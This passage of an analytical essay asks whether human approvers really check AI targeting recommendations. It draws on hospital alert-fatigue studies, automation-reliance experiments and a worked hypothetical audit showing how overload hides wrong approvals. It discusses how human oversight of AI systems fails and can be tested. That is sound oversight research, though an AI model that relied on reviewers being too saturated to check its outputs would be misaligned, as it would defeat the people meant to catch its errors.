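Researchers still lack a standard measure of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. An army using this measure would need to know before a campaign began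 how often its officers catch faulty recommendations.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One compared closing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Others recognised familiar alerts by their colour or title and dismissed them without feeling tired or overloaded. Some of those quick dismissals followed a moment's thought that the doctor found useful, so an override rate or a response time cannot by itself show that someone has alert fatigue.

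### Seconds per alert

In *Alert dwell time* (2015), McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues showed that a hospital could calculate dwell time from logs it already kept. They measured 25,965 drug-interaction alerts over three years. The median dwell time was 8 seconds. The longest was 4,913 seconds, or nearly 82 minutes, and the prescriber probably did not spend that time reading. According to Baysari and colleagues, prescribers closed the ten most frequent alerts in a median of 7 seconds and alerts that appeared only once in a median of 11 seconds.

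Other kinds of alert get even less time. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, examined 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer, for a median of 5.2 seconds. Doctors kept a new alert about high blood pressure open for a median of 10 seconds in its first two months and 6 seconds after that.

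The typical clinician at Duke spent less than a minute a month on these alerts, so the total time probably wasn't why people ignored them. Elias and colleagues suspect that the interruptions matter more.

A short dwell time did not predict mistakes in the one experiment that tested this directly. Baysari and colleagues asked 127 university students to enter 60 drug orders for fictional patients as quickly as possible. Alerts appeared for 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders, depending on the group. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders. Ten of these triggered an alert, and five of those alerts were relevant.

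In the second round, students who had seen few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each one, compared with 10.2 seconds for students who had seen many. But the two groups responded correctly to almost the same share of alerts, 86.7 and 86.2 percent, and students who took longer were no more likely to be right.

The kind of response mattered much more than the time. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the student had to override the alert than when they had to cancel the order. Overriding was easier because it let them complete their list of drugs. The cases were simple and the students had no patients to worry about, so the experiment may underestimate how much time matters with a difficult file.

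How long an alert stays on the screen is also a poor sign of whether someone has looked beyond it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary-care doctors opened from a list. The doctor went straight from the alert to the patient's record only 33.8 percent of the time. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

### Reasons given on demand

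Some hospitals require doctors to explain an override, hoping this will make them think and help the pharmacist who handles the order next. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. The software required a typed reason for every "critical" alert, but 53 percent of the answers were blank, perhaps because pressing the space bar was enough to satisfy the requirement. Reviewers trained in pharmacy found only 20 percent of the responses useful for judging whether the patient was at risk.

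Doctors may have left the field empty because the pharmacist could read the patient's record anyway. The study suggested that a menu of reasons might improve communication, but the Saudi hospitals had a menu and the results were no better. The most common choice, at 43 percent, was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Another 38 percent of the entries were marked as having no reason selected. Doctors typed a comment in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and 68 percent of those comments were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

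In Alabama, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", even though an allergy is not an interaction. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and pick any reason, such as the default. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports that many menu options commit the doctor to a later action, such as lowering the dose or ordering a monitoring test. The doctor has to take that action separately and may forget.

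Even a plausible reason does not necessarily justify an override. In the kidney study, the most common reason given was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers judged only 58 of 180 such overrides appropriate.

Staff can click that they have completed a task when they have not. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) studied an alert that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. Staff clicked that they had recorded the answers in 55 percent of visits where the alert appeared, but the answers were in the record in only 32 percent. Just as the researchers compared clicks with patients' records, an inspector could compare an officer's stated reasons with the log. Staff spent about as long per visit postponing the alert (52 seconds) as completing it (53 seconds).

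### What happens when hospitals remove poor alerts

Removing poor alerts lowers the override rate even if nobody becomes more careful. Suppose the Mayo Clinic switched off the eleven kinds of alert that accounted for half its overrides, and that staff had been overriding 95 percent of those alerts and 75 percent of the others. The number of alerts would fall by about 44 percent, and the overall override rate would drop from roughly 84 to 75 percent, even if staff responded to every remaining alert as before. To show that staff are paying more attention, a hospital has to compare their responses to the same alerts before and after the change.

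When one large US health system moved to commercial software, its alerts about drug interactions increased sixfold. It later turned off the least severe ones, which cut the total by about half, and acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from about 9 to 13 percent. This suggests that fewer distractions help, but doctors still dismissed most of the alerts that remained.

The designers of the kidney software in Boston had also switched off some alerts. They considered those for patients with mild kidney problems relatively unimportant and wanted doctors to take the others seriously. Prescribers still overrode 78.2 percent of the remaining alerts. There was no comparison with the original set, so removing alerts may have helped, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

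Hospitals are slow to remove alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) explores the reasons through interviews with 22 people at a Boston hospital, including clinicians and the staff who approve and maintain alerts. Committees added alerts after accidents or to satisfy regulators, and feared a missed danger more than a false alarm. One technical specialist considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20 percent of the time, and said that reviews of old alerts had fallen behind. More than 400 invited people did not respond, so the interviews may overrepresent those with complaints.

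Target lists can grow in a similar way if people who fear missing a militant lower the software's cut-off score. Hospitals' experience suggests that the people who set the cut-off should have to see how reviewers respond to the names added by lowering it.

### Which lessons carry over to targeting

The hospital data show that trained people with serious responsibilities can give nearly the same response whatever the evidence, and that they tend to choose the response that lets them keep working. There is no obvious reason why officers would behave differently. But a 95 percent override rate in a hospital does not imply a 95 percent approval rate in a targeting cell, because the share of good outputs and the consequences of each response are different.

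An army can design its software so that a recommendation lapses unless an officer names the evidence that identifies the target. An officer's inattention would then lead to people being spared rather than killed. Some valid targets would escape, and an officer in a hurry could paste the same sentence into every file. Hospitals face a milder version of this choice with hard stops, which make an alert impossible to ignore but can also block a treatment that the patient needs.

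Error rates also differ. In Alabama, only 9.7 percent of allergy alerts concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's record, and the researchers believe the hospital could safely suppress at least half of its allergy alerts. Lavender was reportedly right about 90 percent of the time. A doctor therefore has to notice the occasional useful alert, while an officer has to notice the occasional bad recommendation. In both jobs, a person who stops checking will usually be right, and so will have little reason to start again.

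Doctors can also dismiss an alert quickly because they know the patient. A doctor renewing a prescription that someone has taken for ten years may need only two seconds to recognise an irrelevant warning. An officer reviewing a list of names has probably never heard of most of the people on it, and cannot confirm that a listed man is the one in the intercepts by recognising the type of recommendation. Very short decisions are therefore harder to defend in targeting.

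Decision volumes in medicine and targeting are hard to compare. The New York clinicians typically received about 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year, or around 20 per working day. An American officer using Maven reported signing off on up to 80 targets an hour, which at the top rate is 20 every 15 minutes. But alerts interrupt clinicians during other work, whereas reviewing recommendations may be the officer's whole job. The officer might therefore give each recommendation more attention than a clinician gives an alert, if the queue leaves enough time.

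Hospitals can find out whether the clinician or the alert was right much more easily than armies could, because the patient usually survives, the record remains, and a reviewer can look at later blood tests. Even so, few of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. Good records are not enough if nobody is assigned to re-review them. An army would have to plan for re-review before a campaign, because a strike can destroy the evidence a reviewer would need.

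Doctors seldom learn what happened after an override, and Baysari and colleagues suggest that this encourages them to keep overriding. Some of the Australian doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but one described growing "complacent again" when nothing else went wrong. An officer may never hear that a strike killed the wrong man, and so has even less chance than a doctor to learn from the mistake. Planted test cases could supply some of the missing feedback, as they do for airport screeners.

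Medical records are confidential, but hospitals remove the names and publish totals, including some that reflect badly on their own staff. Secrecy also limits what an army can publish, but an army could release similar totals for a past campaign.

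## Reading the four indicators together under heavy workload

Ancker and colleagues' yearly patient totals are weak evidence about an officer whose queue has just grown sixfold. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can cut the time people have and give them advice known to be wrong.

### What pressure does to reliance

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs vanished after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the output of a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

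After a two-second look, participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials, compared with 14.8 percent after a ten-second look. Some of the extra changes were sensible, since people who had barely seen the faces made more mistakes for the software to correct. When the software was wrong, participants' accuracy dropped by 44 percent after two seconds and 31 percent after ten. But the software made only two errors at each viewing time, so chance could explain the difference. Participants also overruled the software when it was correct. With its help they were right 78.9 percent of the time, well below the software's accuracy on its own.

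Those participants were mostly novices. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI advice. Their reliance on the advice rose by a statistically significant amount when time was short. In about 7 percent of cases, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

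*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. Rosbach and colleagues consider the findings mixed and mention an experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

Military evidence is thinner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials and the public in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was correct. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

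The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. They found a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice rounds. The public scored 52 percent, about what guessing would give. The harder trials also hid parts of the aircraft, so comparing them with the easier trials does not isolate the effect of time.

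*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to follow the machine, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this reluctance. These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey software. But someone who distrusts a machine may refuse its good recommendations along with its bad ones, and responding to a survey scenario is very different from reviewing the two-hundredth file of a shift.

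Pressure can also make people trust software less. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the defence company CAE guarded a simulated site with advice from a language model. When the number of threats in ten minutes rose from 5 to 14, their average trust score fell from 70 to 52.5. With 14 threats, they investigated 67 percent of them when they had the assistant and 84 percent when they didn't, probably because reading its messages took time. None of the ten had military experience.

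Fatigue may impair operators in ways that a detection test would miss. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 active-duty personnel awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar scans for threats on the seabed. With software marking likely objects, they detected threats as well as before, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They worked without the software only while alert, so the study doesn't show how they would have performed tired and unaided. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with each one-point rise in their own workload, people were 1.75 times less likely to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed.

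So pressure often increases reliance, but the measured effects are modest, and sometimes pressure reduces it. None of these experiments tested trained officers reviewing target files for weeks at an increasing pace. The fall in performance in the following example is therefore an assumption, chosen to show what an inspector would see if it happened.

### A hypothetical audit

Suppose three approvers each work eight hours a day on target recommendations. They receive 120 a day in March and 720 a day in April, when an offensive begins. The machine error rate is 10 percent in both months. An inspector collects all four indicators, using exercises run at each month's pace to test the approvers on planted cases.

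| Indicator | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Average time available per recommendation | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Rejection rate | 9% | 9% |
| Files opened | 95% | 95% |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Approvals that re-review finds wrong | 2.2% | 6.6% |

The times are 24 working hours, or 1,440 minutes, divided by the number of recommendations. The other figures are easiest to follow with an example of 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong and 90 are correct.

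In March the approvers reject 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 1 correct one. Of the 91 they approve, 2 are wrong, or 2.2 percent. In April they reject only 4 of the wrong recommendations and 5 correct ones. The totals are the same as in March, 9 rejections and 91 approvals, but 6 of the approved recommendations are now wrong, or 6.6 percent.

The rejection rate didn't change because four more missed errors and four more mistaken refusals per 100 recommendations cancelled each other out. An officer with two minutes might refuse a file because it looks thin or names an unfamiliar place, but approve a tidy file about the wrong man. Subtracting the rejection rate from the known error rate doesn't reveal the change either, because it gives a minimum of 1 wrong approval per 100 recommendations in both months, while the actual numbers are 2 and 6.

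The approvers became much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, as their signal-detection sensitivity fell from about 3.1 to 1.3. Their criterion hardly changed, from 0.7 to 0.9, so they had not simply become more lenient.

The share of files opened stayed the same because opening a file takes a second whether or not anyone reads it. Average time was the only easily collected indicator that changed. A commander could attribute the fall to new software that assembles the evidence, and the average alone would not rule that out. An inspector who knew that a typical file takes at least four minutes to read could calculate that the three approvers could read at most 360 of the 720 files in their combined 1,440 minutes.

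*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a study of how institutions review AI output, expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the March queue exactly fills the approvers' day. The April queue needs 8,640 minutes, six times what they have. Keeping the March standard would require 18 approvers or cutting the queue to 120.

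Wrong approvals rise from 2.4 to 43.2 a day, an eighteenfold increase, because the volume is six times as high and the share of errors missed has tripled. The number of errors caught also rises, from 9.6 to 28.8 a day, so headquarters might conclude that the approvers are doing better than ever. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure.

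Twenty planted cases a month is a small sample, but chance would produce a gap as large as 16 caught against 8 only about 2 percent of the time if the approvers' true catch rate had stayed the same. The re-review supports the same conclusion. In random samples of 400 approvals from each month, reviewers would expect to find about 9 wrong ones in March and 26 in April.

### Which combinations mean something

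Combining the indicators into one score would be a mistake. In April, the rejection rate and the share of opened files both look healthy, so an average of all four indicators could hide a problem. The indicators are more useful when one rules out an innocent explanation for a worrying result in another.

| Findings | Conclusion | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections far below the machine error rate, decisions too short for reading, and raw evidence unopened anywhere in the chain | Strong suspicion | Errors are getting through, and nobody checked the evidence that could reveal them |
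| Steady rejection rate, but fewer planted errors caught as the queue grows | Strong suspicion | The approvers reject as much as before but choose less well |
| Most realistic planted errors caught at peak pace, few correct files rejected, and few wrong approvals in blind re-review | The unit is cleared at that pace | The check works, even if decisions are quick |
| Few rejections and quick decisions, with hours of earlier work on each target | Ambiguous | The earlier work may have tested the target's identity or only planned the strike |
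| Planted errors caught, but many wrong approvals in re-review | Ambiguous | Staff may recognise the tests, or real errors may be harder to see |
| Planted errors missed, but few wrong approvals in re-review | The approvers fail, though the strikes may be sound | The machine may make few errors for anyone to catch |

The last row matters more as software improves. If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time and the approvers approve everything, re-review will find that 1 percent of approvals are wrong, which is better than the careful approvers' 2.2 percent in March. The army would have no human check, and it would discover this only when the machine got worse.

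A unit's clearance does not carry over from one month to the next. The inspector should test the unit at the busiest pace its commander intends to use, and at more than one level of machine performance. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers similarly want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, across good, mediocre and poor performance by the technology.

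The public record on Lavender is too thin to place it in any row of the table, because it contains no rejection rate, log or re-review of approvals. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, people still checked Lavender's recommendations in some way, but nobody outside the army can tell how many errors they removed. The reported error rate and 20-second reviews together justify an investigation, but they don't establish what it would find.

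### Who should measure

The unit can act fastest because its supervisors see the queue grow on the same day and can ask for more staff or stop accepting files. They should track time, workload and openings continuously, and investigate any sudden change. But the commander who wants more targets also controls the staffing and the deadlines, and shouldn't grade the result. The software company shouldn't either. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial at Microsoft in which security analysts using the company's own agent did not rubber-stamp its warnings. The result may well be right, but an army about to rely on such a product would want someone else to repeat the trial.

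An inspector outside the chain of command is the best choice to run planted cases and blind re-review. The inspector can be cleared to read raw intercepts and can choose which days to examine without telling the unit. This choice matters because a unit that offers a quiet week for review will look like the March approvers. The inspector must also be able to report to someone other than the commander, who might withhold the findings, as Central Command reportedly did after Minab.

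Before a war, a legislature can decide what counts as a rejection, what pace requires a test, and who receives the results. It can also demand the results for the busiest days and refuse to fund a system whose owner has none. It can't re-review target files, and it would judge even a single file poorly. The American bills of 2026 would create some of the necessary records, but a legislator who received only the rejection rate and the share of files opened would learn nothing from the change between March and April.

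Outside bodies have the least access to intelligence but sometimes have the best information about what a strike hit, because monitors such as Airwars collect names, photographs and witness accounts that may never reach a military database. An inspector could ask such a group what stood at 50 randomly chosen sites without revealing why the army attacked them, though even a list of locations may be sensitive. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend international governance that involves many kinds of stakeholder, alongside practical guidance and training for the people who use the systems. That could produce a shared testing standard, but the inspector would still be necessary because outsiders would not get the military's files.

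### The cost of checking in combat

Officers may object that these checks take people away from the war, and the re-review could take more labour than the approvals themselves. If two reviewers each spend an hour on each of 400 approvals, the re-review takes 800 hours, while the three approvers together work 720 hours in a 30-day month.

A more serious worry is that officers who know they will be judged on wrong approvals will start refusing valid targets. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar tradeoff in reviewing computer-security alerts. When analysts review only a small share of alerts, the system acts on 97.1 percent of real attacks and raises false alarms in 12.6 percent of harmless cases. When they review every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7 percent, but detection falls to 88.5 percent because analysts wrongly dismiss some real attacks. The number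 of missed attacks per 1,000 rises from 29 to 115. These figures are illustrative, since the model assumes that analysts are right about 90 percent of real attacks. In military targeting, soldiers or civilians may die if an overly cautious reviewer refuses to approve a strike on a rocket launcher.

Some military writers think that an enemy who skips human review will be faster. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* calls a human review step potentially "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, asks whether inserting people into machine-speed decisions might make the whole system work worse. Machines also don't suffer from stress. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an Air Force experiment that put human planners under time pressure, and in which 97 percent of one AI tool's plans were viable. But the tool's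 developers had first cleaned up its data and translated the written briefings into a form it could use, so part of its speed came from earlier human work.

The objection is strongest when an attack is under way. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building. Nobody should insert a planted file into that decision or interrupt it for a questionnaire. The program can still save what the approver saw, and a reviewer can examine it the following week. Planted cases can also be used in an exercise. At the April pace, 20 of them would take the approvers 40 minutes, although someone would also need time to prepare them.

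Worry about excessive caution is a reason to measure false rejections, too. In the hypothetical unit, the overloaded approvers rejected 36 valid targets a day in April, compared with about one a day in March. The unit was losing valid targets as well as approving mistaken ones, and its commander could not see either problem from the rejection rate. An army can reward officers for both correct approvals and correct rejections if it can count them.

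### Oversight redesigned for speed

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it rather than drop it. Summers proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay human. Summers also distinguishes the British legal adviser, who asks whether a strike would be lawful, from the policy adviser, who asks whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still turn a needed ally against the war. Weighing that risk is a good use of scarce human attention, but someone still has to check that the target has been correctly identified.

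Reviewers can find the time by giving some files less attention than others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. In Bono's trial, the agent put suspicious emails at the front of the queue, and analysts spent 53 percent more time on the malicious ones.

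Suppose the April unit's software sorts its 720 recommendations into 120 doubtful ones and 600 that look well supported. The approvers spend ten minutes on each doubtful file and 24 seconds on each of the others, which again fills their 1,440 minutes. If 60 of the day's 72 errors are in the doubtful pile, and the approvers catch 80 percent of those and none of the rest, 24 wrong recommendations get through, compared with 43 without sorting. But if the software sorts no better than chance, the doubtful pile contains only 12 errors. The approvers then catch about 10 and let 62 through, which is more than without sorting, even though they look more thorough.

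The sorting therefore needs its own test. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more alerts by itself when operators are overloaded, with an audit log and forced review of a sample. The targeting unit could have a separate team fully review 30 randomly chosen files from the fast pile each day. After a week, those 210 files would contain about 4 errors if the sorting worked and about 21 if it did not.

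Designers can also choose whether approvers spend their limited time before or after seeing the recommendation. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which showing the advice first made people faster under time pressure, with similar accuracy. An air-defence crew may need that speed, but a strike on someone from a list of suspects can usually wait, and the approver can look at the evidence first.

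None of these designs removes the limit on reviewers' time. If the recommendations that need a proper review take longer than the approvers have, the army must add approvers, leave some recommendations waiting, or accept that a machine is deciding part of the list. Santoro, in Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, would accept the last option for fast engagements, with the rules set in advance. An army that makes that choice should say so and stop calling the remaining clicks human approval.
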